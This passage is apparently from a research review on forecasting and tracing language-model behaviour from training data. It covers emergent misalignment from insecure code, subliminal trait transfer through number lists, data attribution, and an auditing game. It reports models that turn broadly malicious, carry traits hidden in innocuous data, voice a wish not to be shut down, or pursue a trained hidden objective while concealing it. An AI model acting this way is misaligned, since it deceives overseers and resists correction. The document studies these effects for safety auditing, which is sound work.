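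In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gave two reasons for concentrating on data: training one architecture on different datasets produces completely different models, and training different architectures on the same data often produces similar representations. The second is a reasonable generalization about well-determined tasks, but it is less reliable when the data leave several solutions open. On the same bracket data, no LSTM learned Equal-Count and no one-layer transformer learned Nested. Similarly, when Chan and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on the same data, only the transformers learned to learn from context.

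One objection to the programme is that trial and error has worked well so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, until higher pressures and temperatures made accidents more serious and a theory of heat became necessary for safety. The history partly supports both sides. Hoogland recounts that after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Engineers could adopt these practical measures decades before they had the theory.

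Another objection is that the relation between data, structure and behaviour may be too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to the interpretable features found in large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. The experiments so far don't settle this, because researchers have calculated an edit and confirmed its effect only in tiny networks.

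Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the data depend on what the network does. An agent that turns left collects and trains on different experience from one that turns right. Developers can still change the environment and the reward, but they can't inspect or edit the full dataset before training, because part of it doesn't exist yet.

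## Forecasting behaviour by reading the training data

Programmers can often tell what source code will do without running it. For example, they can see that "return 2 * x" gives 6 when x is 3. The equivalent for a neural network would be to forecast its behaviour from the training data and the rest of the training setup. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment suggests that this may be hard, because all 100 networks ignored nesting after training on examples that seemed to teach it.

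### A forecast from the objective alone

Some forecasts don't require the data. Most language models are first trained to predict the next token. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and his colleagues argued from this fact that people can anticipate a model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it had to solve in training, which consists of the task, the distribution of text and the architecture. They predicted, for example, that a model will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on mechanical tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

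Decoding a shift cipher takes the same steps for any message. In one such cipher, every letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

Bayes' rule suggests why a good predictor of text might fail like this. Suppose the model isn't certain of its decoding, so the letters favour the right message over a more natural-sounding one by only 3 to 1. If the natural-sounding message is ten times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds are 10 to 3 in favour of the wrong message.

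*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that the forecast still held for OpenAI's o1, even though o1 had extra training to reason through problems before answering. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable, on shift ciphers and on three other tasks, including reversing a list of words.

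o1 therefore showed an effect in the same direction, but anyone using GPT-4's scores to predict o1's would have been far too pessimistic. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and o1's scores are probably just as poor a guide to theirs. The forecast also applies to every model that learned by predicting text, so it can't distinguish between two models with the same objective and different data.

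### Insecure code and general misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the main results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as anyone who had read the data would expect. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

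The researchers ran two controls, described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers paired with requests for insecure code for educational purposes, such as a computer security class. Someone who inspected only the code would have considered this second dataset as bad as the original.

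The difference makes sense in hindsight, because an assistant that hides a security hole from a user is behaving badly and one that provides a requested example is not. But when the team asked AI safety researchers, before publishing, to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. They judged descriptions of results and didn't make forecasts from the dataset, so the survey doesn't quite test whether people can predict behaviour by reading the training data.

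Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, using two random seeds and 240 new prompts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned with both seeds. Three others became more misaligned with one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four large models it tested.

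The length of training also mattered. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. For example, models had seemed to recover quickly when trained on good answers, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. A forecaster would therefore need to know the model, the number of training steps and the test questions, not just that the code is insecure.

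### What the insecure code changed inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, the single-model counterpart of a crosscoder, to break the model's activations down into features. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the ones that had grown most to test their effects.

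The "toxic persona" feature was the most influential. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model examined, including models trained on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

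Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though the reward was only a number. They suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by finding the relevant directions in the activations before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervening on them.

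"Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the examples, but according to research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the general solution has a lower loss and is more stable than the narrow one. This may be why training settles on it. If so, emergent misalignment is a case of implicit bias, and predicting it requires knowing which solutions are easy to reach from the starting model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the starting model matters. Its activations on the test questions, before the narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

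The persona explanation is incomplete, however. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found stronger features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in misaligned models, and weaker ones for refusal and empathy. But most of the features that changed a lot had no obvious connection to alignment, and many concerned the structure of a conversation.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples may not remove all the misalignment a model learns from insecure code. Wang and colleagues appeared to remove it with 200 such examples. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but they still sometimes misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Someone who read only the examples of good behaviour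 would have no reason to look for this.

By November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) had listed 41 datasets that researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment, on subjects as varied as mathematics, sports and aesthetic preferences. Someone who knows these cases would probably forecast better than the researchers surveyed in 2025, but mainly by analogy with earlier training runs, whereas a programmer can work out what a new function does without having seen similar ones.

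### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A reader can see that insecure code is flawed, but in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, GPT-4.1 nano chose the owl 12% of the time before training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

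The trait passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) recounts that a preference for owls didn't transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A toy network with three weights and two outputs, a score for a number and a score for an animal, shows the idea:

number score = a × b

animal score = a × c

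Teacher and student both start at a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, so the number score, ab, is 2 and the animal score, ac, is 1. Fine-tuning the teacher to favour the animal raises a and c to 1.1. Its animal score rises to 1.21, and its number score rises to 2.2 because both scores use a. The student then trains on the teacher's number score alone, with the loss ½(ab − 2.2)². One step of size 0.1 moves a to 1.04 and b to 2.02. This raises the student's animal score to 1.04, although its training data contained no animal scores.

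A larger network could start with the same two scores but compute them with entirely separate weights. The same training step would leave its animal score at 1.

For a model with any number of weights, a squared-error loss and small changes, the relation is

(teacher's change) · (student's change) ≈ step size × (change in the teacher's outputs)²

The left side multiplies the two models' changes weight by weight and adds the products. In the toy network, the left side is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A square can't be negative, so if both models start from the same weights, the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on.

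The theorem covers one small step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will acquire. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas many of the number experiments only give the teacher an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) partly explains how a trait passes from an instructed teacher to a student. An instruction such as "you love owls" has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and the student learns to add a similar vector.

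### How far subliminal learning depends on the starting weights

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning occurs but depends heavily on how the model is trained and what instructions it gets. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, whose flexibility depends on a number called the rank. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, subliminal learning disappeared. The effect also depended on the standard instructions at the start of the conversation. When the researchers told the rank-32 model that it was ChatGPT instead of Qwen, it mentioned wolves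 in only 19.9% of its answers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that paper's title because they got a preference to transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M with plain SGD. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting point. The Pythia models are useful for this because some versions share their initial random weights but saw the data in a different order. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

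| Teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is far stronger and more reliable with them. The exception is when the student receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, transfer between different models was common, and using the same model had no consistent advantage. The data were also less neutral, because the probabilities for animal names carried much of the signal.

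Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that had the same number frequencies but no other structure. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models. Someone who counted the numbers could therefore notice that a number such as 347 was unusually common, but could not tell from the count that this had anything to do with dogs.

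*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the student can link the numbers to the teacher's preference only if it shares the internal structures that connected that preference to the teacher's choice of numbers. The same file can therefore strongly affect one model and barely affect another, much as the same bytes can be different instructions for different processors.

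This is the best argument for counting the starting weights as part of a fine-tuned model's source. Training begins from them, and they also determine what the data mean, so a reader who has the complete dataset but not the starting model is missing an essential part of the source.

The problem extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and a student picked up some of this ability from the teacher's next-token probabilities after the researchers had filtered out digits and task-related words. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own writing but picked up a hidden trait through another model's scores. A forecast may be inaccurate even when the teacher's trait is known. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes becomes more common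 in the student than the trait the teacher had.

### Using models to read the data

If the meaning of the data depends on the model, the model may be the right tool for reading them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for an instruction that would make the original model likely to produce the numbers in a dataset. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the instruction the teacher received gives the lowest possible loss. Finding that instruction exactly is too hard, so the paper's method, SALVE, approximates it. SALVE first uses gradient descent to find a list of vectors that works as an instruction but isn't made of words. It then prompts the model to put this instruction into words, and keeps the sentences that make the dataset most probable.

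In tests on numbers from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced a readable instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Another method, in which a stronger language model looked at examples from the data and proposed instructions over many rounds, failed in all 20 runs. Its proposals described the number puzzle but did not identify the animal.

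SALVE also found the animal in datasets that did not change the preferences of a student trained on them. It can therefore reveal how somebody made the data, but predicting what training on them will do requires knowing how the student learns.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addressed it more directly, with a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour. Forecasters were scored partly on how likely they were to rank a random case where this happened above a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

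Language models that read a sample of the training data and forecast the resulting behaviour did poorly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two frontier models from 2026, were right only about half the time on a balanced set of questions. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them scored 0.448.

The researchers did better by dividing the problem. One language model investigated the dataset and wrote a report, and another used the report to rate how consistently the data pushed towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with the frequency of each misbehaviour in earlier training runs and in the untrained target model. This system scored 0.80 on models and datasets that hadn't been used to fit the formula. It relied almost entirely on one rating, the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour,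 which fits the finding that narrow bad behaviour tends to generalise.

A score of 0.80 is good evidence that training data contain readable warnings. But the system was right on about 70% of a balanced set of questions, well short of what programmers expect from reading code. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the outcomes came from multiple-choice tests. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, models trained on the rest usually did better on those tests, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations.

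Forecasting is easier for some narrower properties. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which passages a model will memorise. This method, too, needs the starting model as well as the data, because it measures how well that model already predicts each passage and how much a single training step would improve the prediction. Trained on one fine-tuning run, the classifier also worked for other subjects, model families and sizes.

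### Predictive data debugging

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, applied the same idea to a much larger and more realistic dataset. It announced the method in June 2026 in *Predictive Data Debugging*, which also promotes Silico, the Goodfire product that includes the method. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

Each example in the data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the model more likely to give responses like the preferred one. The research mainly used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 such pairs that Ai2 made for its Olmo 3 models. Nobody can read all of these pairs, and the model may learn something from them that their makers did not intend. For instance, if the preferred responses contain more links than the rejected ones, the model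 may learn to add links.

Bhalla and colleagues run the starting model on the pairs before any preference training, and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each response. They group features that tend to occur together and pairs that deal with similar topics. For each group of features and each group of pairs, they calculate

score = (average difference within the group of pairs) − (average difference elsewhere)

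where the difference is how much more often the features are active in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose that, among 100 pairs about dangerous requests, features for refusal are active in 20 preferred responses and 60 rejected ones. The average difference is −0.4. If it is +0.1 in the rest of the data, the score is −0.5, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse such requests less often.

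The starting model matters for another reason too. In theory, the best possible result of this kind of training is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its old behaviour. With β = 0.5, a response whose reward is higher by 1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternative. If the starting model gave it only once for every thousand times it gave the alternative, it would still be rare.

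To test the forecasts, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured how the features in its responses changed. The forecasts closely matched the changes in groups of features across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9). They were less accurate for features in responses to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58), partly because some of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data. This is impressive for a calculation made before training. But the test used prompts from Dolci itself and measured the outcome with the same sort of features as the forecast, so it doesn't show that the method would predict emergent misalignment, where the surprising behaviour occurs on prompts unlike the training data.

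The method found things that the makers of Dolci presumably hadn't intended. In some pairs, the preferred response complies with a harmful request presented as fiction, and the rejected one refuses. Standard safety tests confirmed that training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After training, Llama also praised users for nonsensical physics theories and gave more links in answer to sensitive questions, almost all of them invented. Another group of pairs concerned fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the model became more willing to write it, a change no one would have thought to test for.

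In its own account, published in September 2026, Ai2 emphasises that Goodfire needed more than the finished model. It also needed the individual preferred and rejected responses, the checkpoints and a reproducible training recipe. With these, the researchers could trace part of the decline in safety to particular response pairs, change them and train again. Ai2 quotes Goodfire's view that a preference dataset is "effectively 'programming' the model". Both organisations are describing their own work and have an interest in its success. The basic technique has some support from elsewhere. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley and Meta, had already used sparse autoencoders to describe the preferences in such datasets.

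Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of fix:

- removing the responsible examples or tokens
- subtracting a penalty for the unwanted feature from the reward
- adding the feature to the model's activations during training, so that the weights don't have to learn it
- asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked.

They first tested the four fixes on a fault they had planted themselves. Putting responses about goblins in 5% of the data made a model mention goblins about half the time, and all four fixes greatly reduced this. For harmful requests, the penalty worked best, as the only fix that fairly consistently made models with 7 to 70 billion weights refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Goodfire reports that in an earlier project on the model OLMo 2 7B, removing flagged pairs reduced compliance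 with harmful requests by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it by 78%.

Other faults were harder to fix than to find. Of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including the flattery about physics, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement with the best fix, and that improvement was partial. Fixes also had side effects, as discouraging one formatting habit, such as bold type, often reduced others, such as tables and emoji, apparently because the model represents them all partly as a single style.

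Removing the strange fan fiction from the preference data didn't stop the model from becoming more willing to write it. The researchers found a much larger group of the same kind of examples in the data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. They suspect that the model learned the habit there, and that other preference pairs, which only resembled the fan fiction, then strengthened it.

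## Tracing a trained model's behaviour back to its data

Goodfire's researchers linked the strange fan fiction to an earlier stage of fine-tuning only by finding similar examples there, which doesn't show that those examples caused it. The direct test would be to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. But a language model learns from billions of passages, and nobody can afford a separate training run to test each one. With *training data attribution*, researchers try to estimate the result without retraining.

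### Influence functions

Statisticians developed *influence functions* to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to machine learning. The method uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss-minimising weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more in the loss. Removing one of n examples lowers its coefficient in the average loss from 1/n to 0, so multiplying the rate by −1/n estimates how removal would change the weights.

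Suppose the model y = wx has ten training examples. Nine are (1, 2) and one is (1, 4), which is probably a mistake. The mean squared error is lowest at w = 2.2. The influence of the odd example takes three steps to calculate:

1. At w = 2.2, the slope of its own loss, (w − 4)², is −3.6, so it is pulling the weight upwards.
2. The slope of the average loss rises by 2 for every unit of w. This curvature measures how strongly the data as a whole resist a change in the weight.
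3. Dividing the pull by the resistance gives 3.6 / 2 = 1.8, the rate at which w would rise if the example counted for more.

Removing the example should therefore lower w by 1.8 / 10 = 0.18, to 2.02. Retraining on the other nine gives exactly 2. For an input of 3, the estimated output after removal is 6.06, and the actual output is 6.

With many weights, and the loss on a test example as the quantity of interest, the formula is

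influence = −(gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training example's loss)

H is the *Hessian*, a table of curvatures that shows how the slope for each weight changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, corresponds to dividing by 2 in the example. A negative influence means counting the training example more heavily would lower the test loss.

This calculation can find training examples that a similarity search would miss. In a model that distinguished handwritten 7s from 1s, Koh and Liang found that training on one image of a 7 made the model less confident about another 7, because the two images differed so much in the features the model used.

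The Hessian is the most computationally demanding part. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it takes around 10^18 operations. With a billion weights, just storing the Hessian would require space for 10^18 numbers. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using an iterative method to find the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. They could then compare that one result with the gradient of every training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched what happened when they removed images one at a time and retrained.

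The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is usually true of a neural network. In the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained only on the input (1, 1), the loss is flat along a line of solutions, so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small number to the curvature in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that, with such remedies, the formula no longer estimates exactly the effect of removing an example.

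### Influence in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They approximated the Hessian using EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

In the smallest models tested, the training passages that most influenced a piece of text mostly shared words with it. In the largest, they were more often related in meaning and were sometimes in another language. When the largest model wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, the influential passages included science fiction about a computer that wanted to survive. Influence also depended heavily on word order, and a passage that mentioned two linked phrases in the opposite order from the test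 sentence had almost no influence on it.

Sindlinger and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the signal depends more on surface features than on meaning, though they also note the trend towards abstraction in larger models. Grosse and colleagues didn't retrain the large models without the passages they had found. The science fiction is a plausible source of the reply about shutdown, but nobody has shown that a model trained without it would answer differently.

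### Differentiating through the training run

A more accurate method does not assume that training has finished. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one calculation that starts with the importance given to each example and ends with a model's output. It works backwards through every step to find exactly how a small change in an example's importance would change the output.

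A short run of the one-weight model shows why this matters. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a start at w = 0 and a step size of 0.1, training reaches 1.5 after two steps. The ordinary formula assumes that training went all the way to w = 2. Both examples fit perfectly there and have no slope, so it gives each an influence of zero. That is right for a finished run, because either example alone would lead to 2. But if training stops after two steps and the loss on the second example is multiplied by v, the result is

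w = 2 − 2(0.9 − 0.4v)²

At v = 1, w is 1.5 and changes at a rate of 0.8 per unit of v. Reducing v to 0.9 should therefore lower w to 1.42, and retraining gives 1.417. At the same rate, removing the example entirely would lower w to 0.7, but the true result is 0.38. The derivative is exact, but it describes small changes to the data better than large ones.

Attribution methods usually predict how networks trained on different data would behave on average. Because the random seed affects the result, these predictions can't be exact for any one network. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the seed and the order of the data, and predict how a particular network would have turned out if trained on different data. This is more useful for someone investigating a finished model, but it requires the complete training recipe.

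To test MAGIC, they repeatedly retrained the model, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training data. They calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, where 1 means that MAGIC put the retrained models in exactly the right order. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, while existing methods scored only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned with LoRA to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97. EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues had used, did no better than guessing.

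This is a reason to be cautious about the 2023 results, but it doesn't refute them, because a method could be bad at predicting the small effect of removing a random 1% of the data and still be reasonably good at finding the few passages that matter most.

MAGIC is accurate but needs a lot of compute. Explaining each output requires a separate backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself. For the image classifier, this took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Explaining a single answer from a frontier model would take several times the compute used to train it. The method also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects, which isn't true of many standard training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom can often avoid this problem by starting from a checkpoint a few hundred steps into training, but the method then can't account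 for the data used before that point.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost for people with many outputs to explain. One backward pass can trace a weighted mixture of outputs as easily as a single one. Their method, SPELL, chooses a small number of informative mixtures and estimates the individual influences from them, with an extra forward pass for each. They tested it on 500 outputs from each of two models, an image classifier with 10 million weights and a language model with 92 million weights that they fine-tuned on children's stories. These are the correlations with actual retraining after removing 1% of the data:

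| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Story model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods tested, but it reached less than 40% of MAGIC's score with a tenth of the backward passes, and about half with a fifth. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) instead describes a method that does one large calculation, with compute comparable to training, and then quickly predicts how the model would behave without any chosen subset of its data. Its experiments use microgpt, Karpathy's 200-line language model.

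All these tests involve small models or fine-tuning. To measure the effect of one passage in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, researchers need two runs that are identical except for that passage. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes such an experiment with a passage of 194 tokens. The paired runs had exactly the same weights at step 199, on two different machines, so any later difference must have come from the passage. The result applies only to one passage in one run, and getting it required a second run.

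### What the influential examples look like

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, because the examples that have most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Attribution explains a behaviour only if a reader can recognize how the examples it finds relate to that behaviour, so a method could predict the results of retraining perfectly and still explain little.

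Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could detect containing a certain grammatical construction, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right, so they had good reason to think that the removed sentences had taught the first model the answers. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each question came from the removed set.

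The results varied with the construction. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did in the largest model, while a keyword search found only relevant sentences. Many of the other influential sentences were still related. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn about "himself", although a filter for reflexives would not select it.

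Facts were harder to trace. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned both the country and the city, and 66% mentioned just one. Removing the sentences that seemed to support each fact lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removal sometimes corrected a different answer. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model could name Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

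This result counts against the idea that behaviour can be traced to lines of source. A programmer who deletes the line that sets a variable expects the value to disappear, but a model can apparently learn a fact from many sentences that never state it. Imperfect filtering may explain some of the result, since a text can refer to France in ways that a search for names won't catch.

Part of the difficulty lies in the methods, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed some of it in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when each appeared in 50. TRAK, another popular method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

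The explanation comes from the logarithmic loss that language models use. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Once the model has learned a fact well, p might be 0.99 for the word that states it. The factor is then 0.01, so the most important word in the document barely counts, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it further. Yu and colleagues left out the factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. With these changes, a simple gradient comparison found 100% of the correct documents in one setting, up from 1%.

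They also tested the change on an existing collection of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. The change increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC, and from 8% to 40% with TRAK, which used only the change to the loss. Attribution without the change had therefore missed many responsible examples, and better methods may also find more of the support for facts in pretraining.

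Even a correct list of influential training examples doesn't show how they influenced the model. If a story about a frightened computer affected a model's reply about shutdown, the model might have memorized a phrase from it, or learned to play a character whenever a conversation resembles fiction. These would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and telling them apart requires further tests of the model or a look inside it. Conversely, someone reading the weights might find the feature for the fictional character without learning which of a million stories produced it. Susceptibilities connect the data to an internal structure instead of an output, so they fall between the two approaches.

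### Recovering data from a finished model

Attribution requires the training data, which most developers keep private. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (John Morris and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of that data can be reconstructed from the weights. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, because the difference between them shows which way training moved the model. It then searches a large collection of public text for documents whose gradients would push the original model in the same direction.

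Many datasets can change a model's weights in the same way. With a step size of 0.1, one step of fine-tuning on the example (1, 3) moves the one-weight model from w = 2 to 2.2, and so does one step on (2, 4.5). Billions of weights provide far more information about the data than one weight does, but the method still searches for a substitute dataset and isn't expected to recover the original documents.

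When sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on the selected text reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly chosen text and 88% for one trained on the real data. Like a decompiler's output, the selected text is a substitute source that roughly reproduces the original's behaviour, at least on this task.

Julian Minder and colleagues found that activations can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even more simply. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), they ran a model and its fine-tuned version on unrelated text and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, using only the first few tokens. They then added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which is called *steering*, and the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, a model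 that had learned false facts about baking would write about baking. An AI agent with access to these differences was much better at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned on than agents that could only question the model.

The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including some with emergent misalignment or preferences acquired through subliminal learning. But the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting to a narrow subject. If so, they would be much fainter in commercial models, which are fine-tuned on many kinds of data at once, than in the models researchers build to practise on.

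### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied several of these approaches to the same problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed *reward models* would rate highly. Reward models are the networks that score a language model's answers during training. First, they trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to exploit some of those biases and to conceal its objective when asked. The finished model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents.

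Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active when the model behaved oddly, and some of these features concerned reward models and their biases. The teams searched the training data for related terms and found the artificial documents. Behavioural tricks also helped, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

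The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game shows that access matters but not which kind matters more. Searching the data was also unusually likely to work, because the documents explained the biases in plain English. A real hidden objective might arise from rewards or from thousands of examples that never mention it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that succeeded in the earlier games worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data.

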